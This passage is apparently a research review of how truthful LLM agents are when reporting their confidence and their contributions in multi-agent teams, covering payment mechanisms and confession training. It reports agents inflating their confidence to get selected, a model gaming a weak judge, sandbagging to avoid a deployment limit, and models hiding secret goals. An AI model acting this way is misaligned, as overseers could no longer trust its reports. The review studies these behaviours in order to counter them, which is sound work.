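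Discussion can make teammates overconfident even when they want the same result. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence rose by 5.54 points over a discussion when the final answer was right and by 10.49 points when it was wrong. Groups with a wrong answer finished at nearly 90% confidence. Groups with a right answer finished somewhat higher, but the gap had shrunk by about 5 points. An agent's stated confidence would therefore be less informative after the discussion than at the start.

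Agents' stated confidence may carry little information even before they interact. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) recorded agents' confidence before they debated questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Across 24,500 answers, confidence averaged 99.45% for right answers and 97.20% for wrong ones. About 75% of the answers were right, so the agents were overconfident by roughly 24 points. Their confidence also did little to predict who would change their answer. In a smaller group of cases, agents that kept their answers averaged 97.37%, and those that adopted a teammate's answer without being swayed by its reasoning averaged 96.70%.

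In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges became less confident after a debate, and deliberating with other judges only partly restored their confidence. The researchers had given each judge a prior belief, and some of these beliefs were wrong. Afterwards, a judge's confidence in an answer was 10.0 points higher if the answer matched its prior belief, but only 3.5 points higher if the answer was correct.

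That design shows how a high discrimination score can mislead. Judges with a sound prior belief had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89 after the debate, which would have suggested that they could assess themselves well. Judges with a mistaken belief had AUROCs of 0.10 to 0.37, because they were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The first group's confidence may simply have followed a belief that happened to be right. After deliberation in panels of similar judges, the AUROC was 0.44 in one condition and 0.48 in the other, slightly below chance.

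Some designers have agents share their confidence so that more confident agents get more weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, this moves a group toward the right answer over successive rounds. The proof assumes that more confident answers are more likely to be correct. That is no longer true after the agents deliberate, so a team that weights its final votes by confidence could do worse than one that counts every vote equally.

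Earlier work summarized in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that models revise their answers more often when the majority is larger or their own confidence is lower. But models also respond to a claim simply because the prompt repeats it. If four agents give the same answer, the transcript repeats it at least four times, so an agent's higher confidence after a discussion needn't mean that its teammates' reasons were persuasive.

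Models can also lose confidence when their peers don't commit to an answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models' confidence fell about nine times as much when no peer committed to an answer as when six did. An agent on a hesitant team might therefore report low confidence even though its own work was sound. These group studies measure whether answers are right and how agents revise them, but none measures what an agent added to its team.

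### Confidence in one's own contribution

No published study seems to have compared an agent's stated confidence in its contribution with a measure of that contribution. The pairs of agents in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* divided credit and blame but didn't say how sure they were.

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. In its main design, one agent answers part of a question and passes its answer to a second agent, which can search for more evidence before giving the final answer. Fan and colleagues score the first agent's confidence in its part separately from the second agent's confidence in the final answer. With untrained agents running on Qwen3-8B, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.15 for the first and 0.41 for the second. The two scores come from different sets of questions,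 and Fan and colleagues read confidence from the model's internal scores for two marker words instead of asking for a number. Still, the gap suggests that an agent's accuracy in judging its own part may not predict how accurately its team judges the final answer.

An agent can also get its own part right without helping the team. After Fan and colleagues trained the agents for accuracy alone, the pair answered 47.5% of questions correctly, while a single trained agent answered 50.5%. An upstream agent in that pair could be rightly confident in its answer even though the collaboration lowered accuracy overall. Longer chains made the final stated confidence less reliable. With three handoffs, the accuracy-trained team got 17.2% of questions right and had a Brier score of 0.67 (lower is better), whereas stating 17% confidence every time would have scored 0.14.

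A direct test would ask each agent, "What is the probability that the team would have failed without you?" The researcher would then rerun the task without that agent, several times if the results vary, and compare the stated probability with how often the team failed. Separate questions should ask whether the agent's own answer was right and whether the team succeeded, so that the researcher doesn't mistake confidence in one for confidence in another. Agents should also gain nothing from giving a high number, because an agent competing for credit has a reason to inflate it.

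An agent could get a good Brier score without identifying any of the runs in which it mattered. If the team needed the agent in only 10 of 100 runs, it could answer "10%" every time and score 0.09, which is much better than the scores for coding agents.

The AUROC for contribution, like pooled self-ratings, may reflect team success alone, because a team can only have needed an agent in a run that succeeded. Suppose 50 of the 100 runs succeeded, including the 10 in which the team needed the agent. The agent answers 80% after every success and 20% after every failure. Its AUROC for contribution is (40 × 0.5 + 50)/90, or 0.78, even though its answers depend only on whether the team succeeded. Among the 50 successful runs, the AUROC is 0.5.

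## Rewarding and training agents to report truthfully

An agent that benefits from a high rating has a reason to rate itself highly, even if it doesn't believe the rating is deserved. Researchers who only study the answers can avoid this problem by not using them to decide anything. But some designers use agents' reports to decide whose work gets attention, whose vote counts for more or who joins the next team, as DyLAN does with peer ratings. These designers need either a reward rule under which truthful reports earn the highest reward, or agents trained to report truthfully even when another answer would earn more.

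### What a bonus does to an honest score

Suppose an agent believes that its work is correct with probability p, and reports a probability of q. It receives a quadratic score, which is the Brier score turned around so that higher is better: 1 − (q − outcome)². Its expected score is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It costs the agent nothing when q = p, so the honest report earns the most.

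Now add a bonus of b × q, perhaps because the team gives more weight to confident agents. The agent does best by maximizing bq − (q − p)². The slope of this expression, b − 2(q − p), is zero at

q = p + b/2

With p = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the best report is 0.8. The exaggeration costs 0.04 in expected score and earns 0.08 in bonus. (If p + b/2 is above 1, the best report is 1.)

The derivation assumes the agent maximizes its expected score. A language model may ignore the payoff or get the arithmetic wrong, so although the formula shows what the rule rewards, it doesn't predict what a given model will do.

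A bonus of this kind preserves the agents' ranking, because all their reports rise by the same amount until they reach 1. A hard cutoff does more damage. Suppose the team uses the work of the two agents with the highest reports, the second-highest report is 0.65, and being chosen is worth 1 point. An agent that believes 0.60 can report 0.66, losing 0.0036 in expected score but gaining the point. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that increasing the weight of the score never removes this incentive completely, because an agent can always be close enough to the cutoff to gain from a small exaggeration.

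### A payment rule that cancels the gain

Their remedy is the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. Each agent finishes a piece of work and then reports the probability that it is good. The platform, meaning the software that runs the team, uses the work with the highest reports. It then settles up with each agent in four steps:

1. It deducts whatever the agent gained from being chosen.
2. It charges a chosen agent for the value that the other agents lost because it took a place, calculated from their reports.
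3. It checks a random sample of the work, including work it didn't use. If a chosen agent's work passes the check, the agent receives the value of its place.
4. It pays each checked agent the quadratic score for its report.

The platform divides the payments in the last two steps by the probability of a check. For example, if it checks 30% of the work, it divides them by 0.3, which keeps agents' average payment the same as if it had checked everything.

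Suppose there is one place, worth 1 point if the work is good. Agent B reports 0.7, and agent A believes 0.6. If A truthfully reports 0.6, B gets the place and A expects only its score, 0.76. If A reports 0.8, it takes the place and expects 0.6 points for good work, but it loses 0.7 for displacing B and its expected score falls by 0.04. That leaves 0.62, which is 0.14 less than it would expect from telling the truth.

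Zhou and colleagues prove that the truth is always an agent's single best report under this rule, whatever the other agents report. A simpler rule from 2011, which deducts the gain from being chosen and awards only the quadratic score, has the same property. The charge for displacing others matters when agents calculate imperfectly. The smallest loss from a lie that would change who was chosen averaged 0.65 points under the audited mechanism and 0.34 under the simpler rule.

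The researchers tested the reporting rules on 200 web-search queries. Six agents, running on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places. The researchers kept each agent's documents fixed and treated its first stated confidence as its belief. They then asked for a final report under different payment rules. In some cases, they also gave the agent a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each allowed report.

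| Payment rule | Payoff tool | Average distance from first confidence | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at stake | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Gain from being chosen | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| The same gain plus quadratic score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| The same gain plus quadratic score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Gain deducted, quadratic score paid | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
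| Audited mechanism | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Agents' answers to a questionnaire can change even when they have nothing at stake. In the first row, asking again changed the reports by an average of 0.185, so not all of the movement in the later rows is strategic. Compared with these neutral answers, reports rose by an average of 0.218 when agents gained from being chosen, and by 0.070 when they also received the score.

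Being chosen was worth 1 point in these experiments, and the quadratic penalty can't exceed 1, so almost any agent below the cutoff stood to gain by exaggerating. About half of the agents exaggerated without the tool, and about three-quarters did with it. The prompts also differed in other ways, but a rule that rewards exaggeration would plausibly work worse as agents get better at arithmetic.

The results in the last two rows are less impressive than they look. Zhou and colleagues tested both rules only on agents with the payoff tool. The tool calculated payoffs from the agent's first confidence, which was also in the agent's prompt. If the list of allowed reports included that number, as it did in the researchers' exact calculations, an agent could report honestly by picking the report with the highest payoff, without understanding the rule.

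The mechanism also requires the platform to know what being chosen is worth to an agent. The researchers tested this with a program that picked the most rewarding report for each agent. When the platform had the value right, the audited mechanism and the simpler rule always chose the same agents, in the same order, as they would have with honest reports. With an error of 5% in the value, the audited mechanism did so in only 46.5% of cases and the simpler rule in about 15%.

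Checking less work saves effort but makes payments erratic. When the platform checked 10% of the work instead of all of it, the variance of payments was 15 times as high on the search queries and 30 times as high on a database task. The platform checked nobody in more than half of those rounds.

Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof assumes agents care only about their average payoff in the current round and don't collude. For example, suppose one company runs both A and B, and A now believes 0.8 while B still believes 0.7. If B reports 0.2 instead of 0.7, B loses 0.25 points in expected score, but A's charge for displacing B falls from 0.7 to 0.2, so together they gain 0.25 points.

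The researchers also describe the confidence an agent first states as a proxy for its belief. If a model says 90% out of habit, the mechanism preserves the 90%. It can remove exaggeration caused by the payoff, but not the overconfidence models show when nothing is at stake. Better calibration also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one test, discussion among the agents cut the Brier score of their beliefs from 0.414 to 0.198 (lower is better), but choosing agents by the revised beliefs gave worse search results.

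All of this concerns the quality of an agent's own work, not its share of joint work. A designer could adapt the rule by asking each agent how likely the team was to fail without it, then checking a random sample of the answers by rerunning the task without that agent. With five agents and 100 tasks, checking 10% of the answers would take about 50 reruns instead of 500.

Payments based on Shapley values are harder to justify. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents may exaggerate their confidence or send unnecessary messages to look useful, and leaves open whether payments can keep agents truthful when estimates of these values are noisy. Under a quadratic score, random noise alone wouldn't change the agent's best report, which would still be the average it expects. But if the measure systematically overrates agents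 that talk a lot, a talkative agent earns the most by reporting the inflated figure.

### Confessions

Payments work only if the agent responds to them when it answers, whereas training changes how it answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model finishes its answer and is then asked for a separate report, called a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain or ambiguous. During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated and reports it keeps its reward for the answer and earns another for the confession.

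OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, it misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all test runs, not just those with bad behavior. If a model misbehaved in 20% of runs, for example, a 4.4% rate would mean it failed to admit it in 22% of those runs. OpenAI's announcement charts false admissions but gives no overall rate for them.

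OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge to score both its answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge increasingly accepted them. Over the same period, the model's confessions improved until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

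*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this result by arguing that it is easier to admit cheating than to lie about it convincingly. A false denial might fool the judge half the time. A model that admits cheating can point to the exact place where it cheated, which even a weak judge can easily verify. If such admissions convince the judge more than half the time, the model earns more reward by being honest.

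This argument applies to only some questions about teamwork. An agent that copied a teammate's answer can point to the message it copied, but an agent whose correct answer was redundant has no such evidence. OpenAI found that nearly all missed admissions came from genuine confusion, such as a model not realizing it had made a mistake. An agent that doesn't know whether its team needed it is in a similar position, and rewarding honesty can't give it that information.

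Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but after bad behavior the trained model more often admitted that it had failed an objective instead of saying it was unsure. This improvement is useful, but it may come from greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty.

Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit. A post-task questionnaire could have the same problem if it asks what an agent did but not why. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer honestly when asked but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

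They also ask whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own work than about another model's, which a non-participant control could test. A model that confesses directly after the work can still draw on the internal processing behind its answer, but they hadn't tested whether this helps. Neither publication covers reports about shared work.

### Learning to admit small mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a much smaller training set. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and paired each with one correct answer and one false answer, making 770 examples. Each example then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always had to reply honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on the full examples, including the false answers, so the model learned to make mistakes and then admit them.

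They then gave the trained model longer tasks with a secret second goal. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors. It had secret instructions to use only American Airlines, even though other flights were much cheaper, and never to reveal this goal. After the task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

The trained model nearly always admitted to having a hidden goal, which the untrained model always denied. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 would mean admitting every hidden goal and never inventing one. It made false admissions in 0–1% of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. A multiple-choice question followed by more open ones worked best, and starting with an open question led to more denials.

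These results are strong, but they concern what the agent was told to do, not what it did. The model admitted to hidden goals whether or not it had achieved them, and its success rates ranged from 45% to 100%. An agent that tried and failed to sabotage its team might give the same answer as one that succeeded, despite their very different effects on the team.

Li and colleagues also had the trained model answer questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. The trained model detected hidden goals slightly less well than it did for its own tasks and recovered noticeably fewer details, but it still did far better than the original model. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on having done the task. The secret instructions were in the record, and the training led the model to disclose them.

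Two variations of the experiment suggest what to avoid when training agents to report their contributions. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers trained the model only to admit mistakes they had written into its responses, without training it to make those mistakes. The same happened when they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong and trained it to call its answers false, although it apparently believed them. Training it to answer according to its own mistaken beliefs worked considerably better. Training agents to repeat measured Shapley values could fail for the same reason, because an agent often has no way of knowing its own Shapley value.

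After the training, the model followed the system's instructions less often when they conflicted with the user's, 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent honesty could be disobedience, since admitting a hidden goal meant breaking the system's instructions.

Several later projects separate reporting from the model's main work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is inactive while the model does its main work, so the training can't change that work. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single adapter on many versions of a model, each with a known learned behavior, so that each version can describe the behavior it learned. Researchers could try the same design with agents whose contributions are known. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* instead trains agents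 to flag misconduct as they act.

False admissions vary widely between models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5% to 20% of answers to relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since language models sometimes invent citations without being trained to. But a team questionnaire needs a similar test for false admissions, because an agent that readily admits to faults may also say it held back a team that it helped.

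### Learning what the grader expects

The main objection to this kind of training is that the model may learn to say what the grader would conclude from the visible evidence. In the comments on the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues, one reader argued that this is hard to prevent when the grader can't see the problem. Matching the grader's conclusion is always rewarded, while telling the truth is rewarded only when the grader is right. Another reader added that models cope well with random errors in their training but learn consistent ones, and a grader's blind spots are consistent.

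Other readers replied that varied and unpredictable grading should favor honesty, because a model that imitates the grader has to predict what the grader can see and how it decides, while an honest model doesn't. They added that models may start out with a tendency toward honest reporting, which training can strengthen even if some of the rewards are wrong. The first reader accepted that confession training can help while models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected, but expected it to help less with much more capable systems.

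Grading an agent's report of its contribution against reruns is part of the solution, because reruns don't depend on how persuasive a transcript looks. But mixing reruns with an LLM judge brings most of the problem back. Suppose an agent knows that its work was redundant, but the judge reliably concludes that the team needed it. The designer replaces the judge's verdict with a rerun in a random 10% of cases and uses the quadratic score throughout. When asked for the probability that the team needed its work, the agent gets the highest expected reward by answering 90%, although the true probability is 0%. If the agent is rewarded only in cases with a rerun, just as Zhou and colleagues' mechanism rewards only checked work, its best answer is 0%.

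Reruns can't show whether the agent learned to recognize its own contribution or only learned which kinds of transcript tend to score well. To test this, a researcher could train both the agent and an outside model on transcripts and rerun results from one set of tasks, then test both on new tasks where the researcher controls who receives the decisive fact.
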